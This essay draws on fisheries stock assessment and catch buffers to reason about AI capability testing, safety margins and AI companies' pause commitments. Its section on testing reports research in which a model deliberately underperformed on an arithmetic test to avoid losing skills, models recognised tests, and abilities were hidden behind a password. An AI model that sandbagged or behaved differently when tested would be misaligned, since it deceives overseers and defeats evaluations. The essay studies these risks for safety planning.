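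The bias was worst for the stocks in most trouble. With 14 years of hindsight, estimates had halved for collapsed stocks (those below 10% of their maximum) and risen by 23% for healthy ones. For overfished stocks, the old assessments often showed an upturn in their last two years that disappeared in later assessments. Edgar and colleagues call these upturns "phantom recoveries". A manager would have believed that the stock was larger than it was and already growing. Edgar and colleagues found no sign that recent assessments were less biased than old ones. If the bias continues, 24 of the 230 stocks have collapsed, rather than the 13 estimated in current assessments.

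Froese and Pauly (2024) accepted the findings in *Taking stock of global fisheries*, a commentary in the same issue of *Science*, and stressed that current models overestimate both productivity and recovery. Sorting stocks by their latest estimates can exaggerate the pattern, though. The "collapsed" group will include some stocks whose latest estimate is too low by chance, and their older estimates will look too high in comparison. Edgar and colleagues got similar results when they sorted stocks by their condition five years earlier, which makes this less likely to explain the whole pattern. The 11.5% average covers all the stocks, so it doesn't depend on sorting.

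### What a test fails to bring out

AI developers have a different measuring problem, because a model's abilities depend partly on how someone uses it. METR, for example, runs a model inside a scaffold, which is software that gives the model tools and returns the results of its actions. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the staff first try the model on a small set of practice tasks, choose a scaffold and fix any obvious faults. They then run the model six times on each task in the main set, about a thousand runs in all. The process takes at least one to two weeks.

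Users have far longer than testers do to find out what a model can do. In 2023 Tom Davidson and colleagues estimated that most of the improvements people make after training, such as better prompts, tools and scaffolds, raised test scores as much as a fivefold increase in training computation would have. Some raised them as much as a twentyfold increase would have. The UK's AI Security Institute reported in 2026 that models did up to 59% better in simulated attacks on computer networks when they could use 100 million tokens instead of 10 million, and the improvement showed no sign of levelling off. An attacker with a larger budget than the testers could therefore get more out of the same model without any special skill.

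Pre-release tests are often short. METR (2026), for example, had ten business days of access to Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and used five tasks to judge whether the model would dramatically accelerate AI research. METR called the evaluation preliminary and said it was not meant to verify compliance with any of Anthropic's thresholds.

A model may also recognise that it is being tested, and could then behave differently. In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues asked models to distinguish transcripts of tests from transcripts of ordinary use. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, compared with 0.92 for humans.

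Some models have underperformed on purpose. In a 2024 experiment, Apollo Research gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet an arithmetic test along with some documents. The model got 99% right when the documents implied that a high score was desirable, but only 34% when they implied that a high score would lead the developers to remove its arithmetic skills, even though nobody had asked it to do badly. The setting was artificial and the model is now old, but the experiment shows that a model can score well below its actual ability.

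Further training can sometimes uncover a hidden ability. In 2024, Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues trained models to conceal a skill unless the prompt contained a password, and found that training on a few good demonstrations often restored it. This works best when people can provide the demonstrations, so it helps less with abilities that exceed any person's.

Fish can also evade a survey, for example by swimming below the net, but they do so without understanding what the survey is for. If a model evaded a test because it had inferred the test's purpose, testing it more often with the same methods would only make its developer more confident in the wrong answer.

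### When testers run out of hard tasks

METR's best-known measure of AI ability is the time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that a model completes half the time. METR pays experts to do the tasks, or estimates how long they would take, and then fits a curve for each model:

p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time the task takes a human, h is the time horizon and β sets how fast p falls as tasks get longer. If β is 1, a model with a 12-hour horizon completes 80% of three-hour tasks and 20% of 48-hour tasks.

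The curve can be estimated well only if the model fails a fair number of tasks, and by early 2026 the best models were failing too few. In January METR had doubled the number of tasks of eight hours or more, but only to 31 out of 228. In February it estimated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The upper bound was much further from the estimate than the lower bound because hardly any tasks were long enough for the model to fail. In May METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

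Such uncertainty also makes forecasts hard to check. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who later joined METR, guessed that the best horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of the year. After the Opus 4.6 result, she called her forecasts much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). But she did not take the 12-hour figure literally, because the test could hardly be used to distinguish between models at that level.

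The November measurements come from Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), which added much longer tasks to the set. The best models could complete tasks with checkable answers that take a skilled person several working days, and this length was doubling about every 3.6 months. The researchers also added tasks that require judgment. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. Good judgment is a large part of research, so a developer can't tell from a long horizon on coding tasks how close a model is to replacing its researchers.

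The new tasks also have weaknesses. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that most of the human times are estimates and that few of the tasks require judgment. Estimated times were already a problem in the older set, where METR (2026) found in March that only four-fifths of its estimates were within a factor of four of the true time. The choice of tasks often changed a model's measured horizon by a factor of two in either direction. At the present rate of doubling, an error of that size equals 3.6 months of progress.

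Most reanalyses find similar trends in time horizons but different levels. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, varied the treatment of human times and found that the doubling time changed by at most 10%. Counting the people who tried a task and failed, however, raised the horizons themselves by 28–47%, because it implies that the tasks are harder than the successful times suggest. METR's own correction for noisy task lengths lowered the top horizons by about 30%, though METR could not rule out anything from no change to a 60% reduction.

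Task length in hours may also be an uneven scale of difficulty. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) compared how long tasks took humans with how hard AI models found them. The models found two-minute and 30-minute tasks about equally hard, so going from a three-minute to a 30-minute horizon was much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Outside the range of two to 30 minutes, the relationship between human time and difficulty was close to regular.

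METR's tasks are also tidier than most real work, which makes models look more capable than they are on the job. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons extrapolated from METR's results with internal figures based on OpenAI's and Google's own data on AI use. At an 80% success rate, the internal figures were about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment, and nine minutes at Google. The extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. This gap is a good reason not to equate a model's time horizon with the length of job it could take over from an employee. It is less reassuring about misuse, because an attacker can choose tasks that suit the model.

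Observing research inside a company avoids artificial tasks, but the results are hard to interpret. METR had unusually deep access to Anthropic in October 2026 and still reported that much of the confidential evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways. Shortly before Anthropic declared its research threshold met, Cotra (2026) concluded in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the company had already crossed it, based on METR's public report.

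### Errors that all lean the same way

Errors in estimating a fish stock do much less damage when they vary in direction than when errors of the same size always go the same way. Suppose a stock grows by 20% a year, and managers plan to catch one-sixth of it after each year's growth, which would keep it level. If they alternate between overestimating the stock by 50% one year and underestimating it by 50% the next, it is still at 97% of its original size after six years. If they overestimate it by 50% every year, it is at 53%.

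Repeating a test reduces only the first kind of error. Averaging nine independent tests cuts the random error to a third, but if all nine testers used a poor scaffold, the average will be too low by as much as each test was. The average will also look more precise, so the developer may feel safe leaving a smaller buffer.

In AI testing, the variation between individual runs and much of the error from the choice of tasks are random. The elicitation gap, short testing periods and deliberate underperformance all make a model look weaker than it is, which makes its developer overconfident. Test tasks that are tidier than real work make it look stronger. Nobody knows how these biases add up, and their combined effect probably differs between threats. For work inside a company, the tidiness of the tasks may matter most. For cyberattacks, the elicitation gap is the greater worry, because success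 is easy to check and an attacker can try many times.

Random errors can make a developer overconfident if it repeats only the tests whose results it dislikes. Suppose a model has crossed the threshold and each test has a 30% chance of missing this. A developer that accepts the first result will be wrong 30% of the time. One that repeats an alarming test up to twice, and stops at the first reassuring result, will be wrong 66% of the time.

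The errors also tend to grow as the limit approaches. Edgar and colleagues found the largest overestimates in collapsed stocks, where overestimates do the most harm. AI testers run short of hard tasks just as models become most capable, and a more capable model is probably better at recognising a test.

Developers could measure part of their own bias with a method like the one Edgar and colleagues used. They would keep old models and retest them with the best current methods. If a model that scored 60 before its release scores 75 two years later, the original test missed at least 15 points. Recording these gaps across many models would show whether they were shrinking and give developers a first estimate of how far to correct a new score. Retesting would not reveal abilities that the later methods also fail to bring out, and it would come too late to change the decision to release the old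 model.

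## How large the buffer has to be

Fisheries scientists calculate the size of a buffer from the likely error in their estimate and the risk of crossing the limit that managers will accept. The same calculation works for AI, but developers have no measured value for the most important error, and plausible guesses for it can give a buffer as large as the whole remaining distance to the threshold.

### The 95% rule in the north-east Atlantic

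The International Council for the Exploration of the Sea (ICES) advises governments on fish stocks in the north-east Atlantic. It calls the limit reference point Blim and sets a precautionary level, Bpa, above it. According to Magnusson's software documentation page *Bpa*, comparing a stock with Bpa shows whether managers can be at least 95% sure that the stock is above Blim.

Errors in stock estimates tend to be larger for larger stocks, so scientists treat them as percentages and work with the natural logarithm of biomass. Suppose the error in that logarithm follows a normal (bell-shaped) curve with standard deviation σ. If σ is 0.2, about two-thirds of estimates fall within roughly 20% of the truth. In a normal curve, 5% of the area lies more than 1.645 standard deviations below the centre. So if the estimate is B, there is a 5% chance that the logarithm of the true biomass is below ln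 B − 1.645σ.

Bpa is the estimate at which this lower value just reaches the limit:

ln Bpa − 1.645σ = ln Blim

Bpa = Blim × e^(1.645σ)

Bpa is then 1.39 times the limit when σ is 0.2, 1.64 times when it is 0.3 and 1.93 times when it is 0.4. For a limit of 100,000 tonnes, doubling the error from 0.2 to 0.4 widens the buffer from 39,000 tonnes to 93,000.

For sandeel in one part of the North Sea, ICES (2025) gives a limit (Blim) of 105,809 tonnes, a σ of 0.17 and a Bpa of 140,824 tonnes, so the buffer is about 35,000 tonnes. In a 2022 review of reference points, ICES describes the usual relationship as Bpa = 1.4 × Blim, which corresponds to a σ of about 0.2.

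### The American method

Managers in the United States apply the buffer to the catch instead. They start from the overfishing limit, which is the catch that would result from fishing at the rate expected to give the largest lasting yield. If the estimate of this limit is as likely to be too high as too low, a catch set exactly at it has a 50% chance of being overfishing. Managers therefore choose a smaller probability, called P*, and reduce the catch to match:

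permitted catch = overfishing limit × e^(zσ)

Here z is the point on a standard normal curve with a share P* of the area below it. For a P* of 40%, z is −0.253. With a σ of 0.36, the permitted catch is then 9% below the overfishing limit. Accepting a 30% chance of overfishing would mean a 17% cut, and accepting a 5% chance would mean a 45% cut.

The value of 0.36 comes from *A meta-analytic approach to quantifying scientific uncertainty in stock assessments* (Ralston, Punt and colleagues, 2011), which used 81 assessments of 17 well-studied stocks on the US west coast. For each stock and year, the paper compared each assessment's biomass estimate with the average across assessments, on a logarithmic scale. The standard deviation of the pooled differences was 0.36. Even for Pacific whiting, one of the best-studied stocks, estimates of the 1985 spawning biomass from 15 assessments ranged from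 1.2 to 5.9 million tonnes.

Assessors had been overconfident. The uncertainty they calculated within a single assessment averaged 18%, but the variation between assessments was 37%, because each assessment holds assumptions such as the rate of natural deaths fixed, while the next team may change them. Shortspine thornyhead, a deep-water fish, had both the smallest stated uncertainty, 9%, and the largest variation between assessments, with a σ of 0.92. The ICES formula would give a buffer of 16% above the limit using the stated uncertainty, but would require a stock more than four and a half times the limit using the variation between assessments.

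Ralston and colleagues describe 0.36 as a lower bound. It leaves out errors in forecasting, errors in estimating the best fishing rate, and errors caused by changes in climate and ecosystems. Successive assessments also reuse much of the same data, so they can give similar results and still be wrong.

Later researchers have tried to capture more of the error. *Estimating among assessment variation in overfishing limits* (2019), a paper for the Pacific Fishery Management Council, examined variation in the overfishing limits themselves. Ralston and colleagues had used biomass as a stand-in for those limits. Another study, summarised in the Lenfest Ocean Program's *Buffers for Scientific Uncertainty in Stock Assessments*, compared assessments of the same stocks using a statistical model that pools information across stocks. A larger σ requires a deeper cut. If σ were 0.5, limiting the chance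 of overfishing to 40% would require a 12% cut instead of 9%.

The council also used larger values for stocks it knew less about. Its original defaults were 0.72 for stocks with limited data and 1.44 for those with very little. At a P* of 40%, these mean cuts of 17% and 31%. Dangerous AI capabilities are more like the stocks with very little data than like Pacific whiting.

An AI developer could copy the method of estimating σ, but copying a P* of 40% would be reckless. Overfishing in this sense means taking somewhat more than the best long-term rate in one year, and managers can make up for it the next year. Falling below Blim is more serious, so ICES allows only a 5% chance of it.

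### What the formulas leave out

The ICES formula treats the limit as exactly known. In the 2022 ICES review, Mikael van Deurs reported on 51 stocks of small open-water fish and found considerable uncertainty in Blim, which depended on the method and the number of years of data. If the limit has an independent error of 0.3 and the stock estimate has an error of 0.2, the combined σ is √(0.2² + 0.3²), or 0.36. The precautionary level then rises from 1.39 to 1.81 times the limit.

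The limit may also be in the wrong place. Across 69 stocks in the review, Blim ranged from 1.3% to 38% of the unfished stock, with a median of about 10%, and the median for Bpa was 14%. The commission that manages tuna in the western and central Pacific sets its limit at 20%, so the entire buffer for a typical ICES stock lies below the tuna commission's limit. ICES's *Workshop on the calculation and evaluation of new reference point* recommends that Blim always be above the level at which depensation begins, if scientists can estimate that level.

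With very poor data, a 95% buffer can rule out fishing entirely. At a σ of 1.44, the ICES formula puts the precautionary level at 10.7 times the limit. If the limit is 10% of the unfished stock, even a stock that nobody has ever fished would fall below the precautionary level.

The formula also ignores bias, and Edgar and colleagues found that overestimates of stock size are common. Suppose σ is 0.2 and a stock is estimated to be exactly at Bpa, but the estimates run 20% too high. The chance that the stock is already below the limit is then 23%, not 5%.

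The buffer can also shrink between assessments. A stock that shrinks by 15% a year loses 28% in two years, enough to take it from 1.39 times the limit to the limit. Managers who act on a two-year-old assessment may therefore have no buffer left, even if the assessment was accurate when scientists made it.

The 5% risk applies to a single decision. If a manager kept a stock exactly at Bpa for 20 years and each year's error were independent, the chance of falling below the limit at least once would be 64%. Real errors persist from year to year, so the true figure would be lower, but a developer that approaches a threshold many times would still face a total risk above 5%.

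### Barents Sea capelin

Norway and Russia apply a stricter version of the 95% rule to capelin, which die after spawning. Each autumn, scientists from both countries measure the stock with sonar. They count fish longer than 14 centimetres as maturing and use a model to project how many will survive until 1 April, when they spawn. The model subtracts natural deaths, including the capelin that young cod will eat. The two governments then set the largest catch that leaves a 95% chance of at least 200,000 tonnes of spawners. If no catch meets that test, the fishery stays closed.

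In autumn 2025, scientists found 124,000 tonnes of maturing capelin and expected cod to eat 74,000 tonnes of them between January and March. After accounting for other natural deaths, *Advice on fishing opportunities for Barents Sea capelin in 2026* (Bogstad, Karlson and colleagues, 2025) gave a central forecast of 29,000 tonnes of spawners with no fishing. It put the chance of reaching 200,000 tonnes at 0%, and so advised catching nothing.

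The figure of 200,000 tonnes already included a buffer. The smallest spawning stock known to have produced a good generation of young was an estimated 96,000 tonnes, in 1989, and scientists added an allowance for uncertainty. In 2022 an ICES review separated the biological limit from the buffer. It set the limit at 68,000 tonnes, based on data for 1990, and kept 200,000 tonnes as the amount of spawners that has to survive fishing.

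The 95% requirement comes on top of this. In the four seasons with fishing from 2018 to 2024, the central forecast of spawners left after the permitted catch was between 424,000 and 590,000 tonnes. That is two to three times the level in the rule and six to nine times the biological limit, whereas the usual level for ICES stocks is 1.4 times the limit. The buffer is so large because the sonar survey and the six-month forecast of what cod will eat are both very uncertain.

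According to *Barents Sea Capelin* (Bogstad, Karlson and colleagues, 2025), the governments asked ICES about weaker rules that would require only 80%, 85% or 90% certainty. ICES concluded in 2016 that none of these was precautionary, and the governments kept the 95% rule.

In 2024, scientists simulated versions of the rule that had to leave 100,000, 150,000, 200,000 or 400,000 tonnes of capelin. All four kept the risk of falling below the biological limit under 5%, as long as the surveys were accurate and scientists judged their precision correctly. When the surveys overestimated the stock or were less precise than assumed, the risk at 100,000 tonnes was notably higher. At 400,000 tonnes, the fishery was often closed. The worst results came from guaranteeing fishers a small minimum quota, between 25,000 and 75,000 tonnes, however few capelin there were, which eventually caused the simulated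 stock to collapse.

Scientists began using the 95% rule in their advice for the 2000 season, and the governments adopted it in 2002. They closed the fishery in 12 of the 25 seasons from 2002 to 2026 (2004–08, 2016–17, 2019–21 and 2025–26). They set a quota above the advice only once, in 2015, when scientists recommended 6,000 tonnes and the governments allowed 120,000. The fishery closed the next year. The extra catch was probably not the main cause, because the stock had already fallen from 4.0 million tonnes in autumn 2013 to 1.7 million in autumn 2014.

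The rule did not prevent collapses. Capelin had collapsed twice before the rule existed, in the late 1980s and the mid-1990s, and collapsed again in the mid-2000s. A fourth collapse is now under way. Havforskningsinstituttet's *Tilrår fortsatt fiskestopp for lodde i Barentshavet i 2027* (2026), an announcement by Norway's marine research institute, reports that in autumn 2026 the maturing stock was at its second-lowest level since measurements began in 1972. It links the weak generations born after 2020 to an abundance of young herring, which usually harm capelin recruitment. The Institute of Marine Research's *Advice on fishing opportunities for Barents Sea capelin in 2027* (2026) recommends a third consecutive year without fishing.

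This type of buffer limits the harm from fishing, but it cannot improve sea conditions for capelin. It works because managers can stop fishing and wait for the stock to recover. The total stock rose from 100,000 tonnes in 1987 to 5.8 million in 1990, after three years with almost no fishing. A developer who finds that a model has passed a dangerous threshold can withdraw it, but can't count on a similar recovery if the harm has already happened or someone has stolen the weights.

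### Buffers in AI companies' policies

The leading AI companies' first safety policies set testing intervals in effective compute. Anthropic's policy of September 2023 required tests after every fourfold increase, and every three months to catch improvements from fine-tuning and better tools. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, of December 2023, called for tests whenever effective compute more than doubled. Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, of May 2024, aimed for tests after every sixfold increase and every three months of fine-tuning progress.

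Anthropic also set a safety buffer, with tests meant to give a warning while a model was still a sixfold increase in effective compute away from the dangerous ability. The buffer was larger than the fourfold increase between tests so that training could continue safely during testing.

These multiples are easier to add as powers of ten. A tenfold increase counts as 1, a sixfold increase as 0.78, a fourfold increase as 0.60 and a doubling as 0.30. A full testing interval would use up 0.60 of Anthropic's 0.78, leaving 0.18, or a factor of 1.5, for errors in the tests and in the location of the threshold. Improvements made after training could use up more than that. Davidson and colleagues' typical improvement is worth a fivefold increase in computation, which counts as 0.70. The three-monthly tests would have caught some of these improvements, but probably not those that outsiders made after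 a model's release.

All three companies later moved away from fixed buffers. In October 2024 Anthropic kept the fourfold trigger but lengthened the other interval to six months of improvements. It also asked staff to forecast informally whether a model might cross a threshold before the next round of tests. By 2026 it relied mainly on periodic risk reports. OpenAI's 2025 framework dropped the twofold trigger and combined automated tests, which the company can run often, with slower investigations by experts. Google DeepMind's 2025 revision uses alert levels below its thresholds, and allows for more frequent tests or lower alert levels if progress outpaces the existing buffer.

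These policies are more flexible, but without a published number, outsiders can no longer check whether the buffer is large enough. OpenAI paused in August 2026 because it could no longer rule out that Astra had reached its Critical level. This rule is much like Bpa, which also requires managers to act before they are sure that a stock is below the limit. But ICES states how sure managers have to be, while "rule out" could mean 95% confidence or 99.9%.

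The European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which companies can sign voluntarily to show that they comply with the AI Act, explicitly requires a safety margin. Signatories agree to decide in advance what level of risk is acceptable and to include a margin when they compare a model's risk with that level. The margin has to allow for abilities that improve after the assessment, tests that miss some of what a model can do, and safeguards that people get around. The law firm Gilbert + Tobin describes this as quantifying the margin based on past gaps in evaluations.

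That list covers several of the errors that the fisheries formulas leave out. The code also lists the historical accuracy of similar assessments as a consideration, the kind of evidence Ralston and colleagues used. But it sets no minimum margin, and companies choose their own level of acceptable risk, as CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out. Setting that level beforehand at least makes it harder to relax the standard when a model is ready for release.

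### A worked example for an AI developer

All the inputs in this example are invented. Distances are in powers of ten of effective compute, so a distance of 2 means a hundredfold increase.

A developer has just tested its best model and estimates that the dangerous capability threshold is 2.0 away. The standard deviation is 0.5 for the threshold's location and 0.3 for the model's position. Because the two errors are independent and can partly cancel out, their combined standard deviation is √(0.5² + 0.3²), or 0.58. A 95% buffer against both errors is 1.645 times that, or 0.96.

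The other allowances all go in one direction, so they add up in full. The developer expects better prompts, tools and fine-tuning to add the equivalent of 0.5 after the test. It tests after every fourfold increase, so the model could advance by another 0.60 before anyone checks again. The buffer is therefore:

0.96 + 0.50 + 0.60 = 2.06

The developer should already have stopped, because another fourfold step would leave it 1.40 from the estimated threshold, and it needs a buffer of 1.46 to cover errors and later improvements.

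At the present level, there is about a 0.5% chance that the model is past the threshold or will be once people learn to use it better. One more fourfold step raises that chance to 6%, a second to 31% and a third to 70%. A developer that took the first step because it only narrowly missed the requirement would face a much higher risk if it used the same argument to take the second.

The result depends heavily on the inputs. Each row below changes one assumption and leaves the others as they were.

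| Change | Buffer needed | Distance to spare |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.06 | −0.06 |
| Perfect knowledge of the model's position | 1.92 | 0.08 |
| Tests after every doubling | 1.76 | 0.24 |
| Error in the threshold halved to 0.25 | 1.74 | 0.26 |
| Later improvements worth 0.7 instead of 0.5 | 2.26 | −0.26 |
| Both standard deviations doubled | 3.02 | −1.02 |
| Accepted risk of 1 in 10,000 instead of 5% | 3.27 | −1.27 |

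More frequent testing is the easiest improvement, because it needs no new science. Perfect tests help less, because most of the error is in the estimate of the threshold. The row with doubled standard deviations is realistic if developers are as overconfident as stock assessors, whose stated uncertainty was about half the variation between assessments. In that case the developer should have stopped at a tenth of its present effective compute. The last row uses a risk level closer to the nuclear industry's, but normal curves are unreliable so far from the centre, and the buffer required could be considerably larger.

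Each of these calculations is only as good as its estimate of the error in the threshold. Ralston and colleagues could estimate σ because scientists had assessed the same stocks repeatedly. To get a comparable figure for AI, several independent teams would have to estimate the same threshold and revise their estimates as evidence came in.

The example also assumes that training stops at once. In Anthropic's illustration of an ordinary year, effective compute grows ninefold, or 0.95 on this scale. Taking three months to halt would add 0.24 to the buffer, or 0.48 if progress were twice as fast. The buffer of 2.06 alone equals about 26 months of ordinary progress. A developer who kept it would stop with less than a hundredth of the effective compute at which it expected danger.

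A developer that keeps its model's weights secure and can withdraw access could reasonably argue for a smaller buffer, because it could watch for improvements after release and respond to them instead of allowing for them in advance. Removing that allowance entirely reduces the buffer to 1.56, which leaves room for one more fourfold step but not two. A developer that publishes its weights can't use this argument.

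## Rules fixed in advance

A buffer is useful only if the people in charge stop when they reach it. In 1989 Canadian scientists advised a northern cod catch of 125,000 tonnes, but the government allowed 235,000. Managers now try to prevent such decisions by agreeing on their response before they see the next assessment. *Harvest control rules in modern fisheries management* (Kvamsdal, Eide and colleagues) compares these managers to Odysseus, who tied himself to the mast so that he could not steer towards the Sirens. The same image comes up in arguments about Anthropic's promise to pause, which the company withdrew in February 2026.

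### The shapes a rule can take

A harvest control rule needs an agreed way of measuring the stock, reference points to compare the result with, and an action for each result. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Harvest Strategies* warns against changing one of these parts alone. If managers switch to a survey that gives higher numbers but keep the rest of the rule, the catch goes up even though the stock has not grown.

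Under a constant-rate rule, boats take the same share of the stock whatever its size. A threshold rule allows the full rate down to a cutoff and closes the fishery below it. A sloping rule lowers the rate as the stock shrinks. ICES uses a sloping rule for many stocks. Once the spawning biomass B falls below a trigger level, the permitted fishing mortality is:

F = target F × B / trigger

If the target rate is 0.3, the trigger is 100,000 tonnes and the stock is 60,000 tonnes, the permitted rate is 0.3 × 0.6, or 0.18. If fishing at that rate would still leave the stock below its limit, ICES advises a smaller catch or none. The table compares the three shapes, ignoring natural deaths and treating all the spawning fish as catchable.

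| Estimated stock (tonnes) | Constant rate | Closure below 50,000 | Sloping rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 25,900 | 25,900 | 25,900 |
| 60,000 | 15,600 | 15,600 | 9,900 |
| 40,000 | 10,400 | 0 | 4,500 |

Under the sloping rule, a 40% fall in the stock cuts the catch by 62%, because boats take a smaller share of fewer fish. Errors in estimating the stock also matter less. If the stock is really 45,000 tonnes but scientists estimate 55,000, the threshold rule allows a catch of 14,300 tonnes instead of none, while the sloping rule allows 8,400 instead of 5,700. A sudden closure puts the whole cost on fishers at once, which gives them a strong reason to dispute the estimate.

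Governments often add exceptions that weaken a rule. The European Union's 2004 recovery plan for North Sea cod called for lower fishing mortality and a growing stock, but it limited changes in the quota to 15% a year. At that pace, a 60% cut takes six years. Kvamsdal and colleagues found that the limit on yearly changes took precedence, and fishing mortality did not fall below the plan's ceiling until 2007.

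### Testing a rule against many possible truths

Managers can test a rule by computer simulation before they use it in a real fishery. In management strategy evaluation, scientists write down different hypotheses about a stock, such as how fast it reproduces and how much illegal fishing goes on. They discard any that don't fit the past data and simulate the fishery year by year under each of the rest. In each simulated year, the computer generates a survey with realistic errors, applies the rule to the survey result and removes the permitted catch from the stock. Scientists often run hundreds of such scenarios. Managers, who have already decided what risks they will accept, then choose the rule that does best across the scenarios.

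Suppose managers want a stock to stay above 20% of its present size for ten years. They are considering a constant catch of 20% of the estimated stock and a sloping rule, which reduces that 20% in proportion once the estimate falls below the present size. Each year boats take their catch, and the remaining stock then grows by a fixed percentage. After ten years, the stock is at these percentages of its present size:

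| What is true | Constant rate | Sloping rate |
|---|---|---|
| Stock grows 25% a year, estimates are right | 100% | 100% |
| Stock grows 10% a year, estimates are right | 28% | 55% |
| Stock grows 10% a year, estimates are 50% too high | 7% | 27% |

The sloping rule meets the managers' goal in all three cases, so they can adopt it without first finding out which case is true. This is the method's main attraction for anyone facing a limit of uncertain location. Its weakness is that the true case may be one the scientists did not imagine. Managers therefore usually re-examine a rule every three to five years, and can revise it earlier if something happens that the simulations did not cover.

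An AI developer could test a stopping rule the same way, by simulating many possible thresholds, errors in capability tests, and delays. But without a record of crossed thresholds, the developer could not rule out unrealistic scenarios, so the results would depend heavily on which scenarios it included.

### Pacific sardine

The United States has used a fixed formula for Pacific sardine, off its west coast, since 2000:

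H = (B − C) × f × d

H is the permitted American catch and B is the estimated biomass of fish at least a year old. C is a cutoff of 150,000 tonnes, below which the main fishery closes. f is the share of the biomass above the cutoff that boats may take. It varies between 5% and 20% with the sea temperature over the previous three years, because sardines reproduce better in warm water. d is the share of the stock assumed to be in American waters, set at 87%. The catch may never exceed 200,000 tonnes.

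With f at 15%, the catch falls from about 110,900 tonnes to about 6,500 as the stock falls from a million tonnes to 200,000. Fishers therefore lose 94% of their catch before the stock reaches the cutoff, and the closure takes away little more.

In April 2015 the estimate dropped to about 97,000 tonnes, and managers quickly closed the fishery. The stock kept shrinking. By 2019 the estimate was about 28,000 tonnes, and the government declared the stock overfished. The main commercial fishery was closed for the eleventh season in a row in 2025–26.

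Managers followed the rule, but the sardine stock still collapsed. Sediments on the sea floor show that sardines had boomed and crashed for centuries before industrial fishing, so the stock might have collapsed without fishing, though fishing may have made the collapse worse. In 2012 Juan Zwolinski and David Demer warned that cold water and heavy fishing were about to bring the stock down. Managers had also removed the formula's temperature term in 2011 because of a reanalysis that turned out to be flawed, and they did not restore it until 2014. A rule fixed in advance can hold off political pressure, but it can still fail if the science behind it is wrong.

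### When quotas exceed the advice

American law helps to explain why managers closed the sardine fishery so readily. Since 2006, it has barred the regional councils that manage federal fisheries from setting annual catch limits above the level their scientific advisers recommend. In the European Union, fisheries ministers can depart from scientific advice. Griffin Carpenter and colleagues reported in 2016 that ministers had set about seven in ten quotas above the advice between 2001 and 2015, and that quotas exceeded it by 20% on average.

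Kvamsdal and colleagues blame the way the ministers decide. Each minister answers to a national fishing industry, and better boats leave each country with more fishing capacity than the stock can support. From 2001 scientists advised closing the North Sea cod fishery, but fishing continued. The stock later recovered for a time. Then, in 2025, ICES advised catching no cod in 2026 from the stock that includes the North Sea, largely to protect its depleted southern part. The EU, Britain and Norway instead cut the quota by 44%, which is still painful for fishers.

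Northeast Arctic cod, which Norway and Russia manage together, is a more encouraging case. According to figures in Kvamsdal and colleagues' paper, the quotas the two governments set from 2000 to 2003 together exceeded the advice by 83%. They began to use a harvest control rule in 2004. From then to 2015 the excess was only 5%, and in six of those twelve years the quota did not exceed the advice at all.

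The rule probably deserves only part of the credit. The stock was growing, so obeying the rule usually meant large quotas, and from 2005 the scientists' advice was mostly to apply the rule the governments had already chosen. A quota also controls only the catch that boats report. In 2005 unreported fishing took the total catch 32% above the quota. The stock has declined more recently, and the governments set the 2025 quota at 340,000 tonnes when scientists had advised about 312,000. That excess is far smaller than those before 2004, which suggests that the rule still restrains the governments when it requires smaller quotas.

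### What happened to Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, was a threshold rule that required a set of safeguards for each level of AI capability. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original text, under which Anthropic had to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if scaling outpaced its ability to follow the safety procedures.

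The October 2024 revision retained the promise but relaxed two testing requirements that Anthropic had just missed. Anthropic disclosed then that it had finished one round of tests three days late, and that in one domain it had not designed its tests to establish the required sixfold safety buffer. It considered the added risk minimal. It relaxed the requirements because the three-month schedule had led to rushed tests and nobody knew how to calculate the buffer reliably.

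In March 2025 Anthropic dropped a commitment to define the tests for each safety level by the time it had models at the level below. In May it excluded sophisticated insiders, such as employees with unusual access and skill, from the threats its next security standard had to stop, and began applying that standard to its models. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still called the policy a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

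Version 3.0, of February 2026, removed the promise to pause regardless of what rivals did. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, call it the policy's most significant update so far. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says it cannot commit to the second list alone. It also publishes safety goals that it calls non-binding, though they can still have an effect. Anthropic finished one of them, a system for finding ways around its own safeguards, in October 2026, almost three months early, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*.

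Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (July 2026) contains two conditional promises to delay. Both apply only to "highly capable" models, roughly those that meet the policy's threshold for automated research. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay development and deployment until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models have contained the risk, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

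Neither promise applies if a close rival has weak safeguards. Anthropic considers that situation likely enough to prepare for, and commercial pressure to continue would be greatest then. The company says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too, and an April 2026 revision makes clear that it remains free to do so. But it could always choose to pause, and the original promise was meant to prevent it from choosing to continue.

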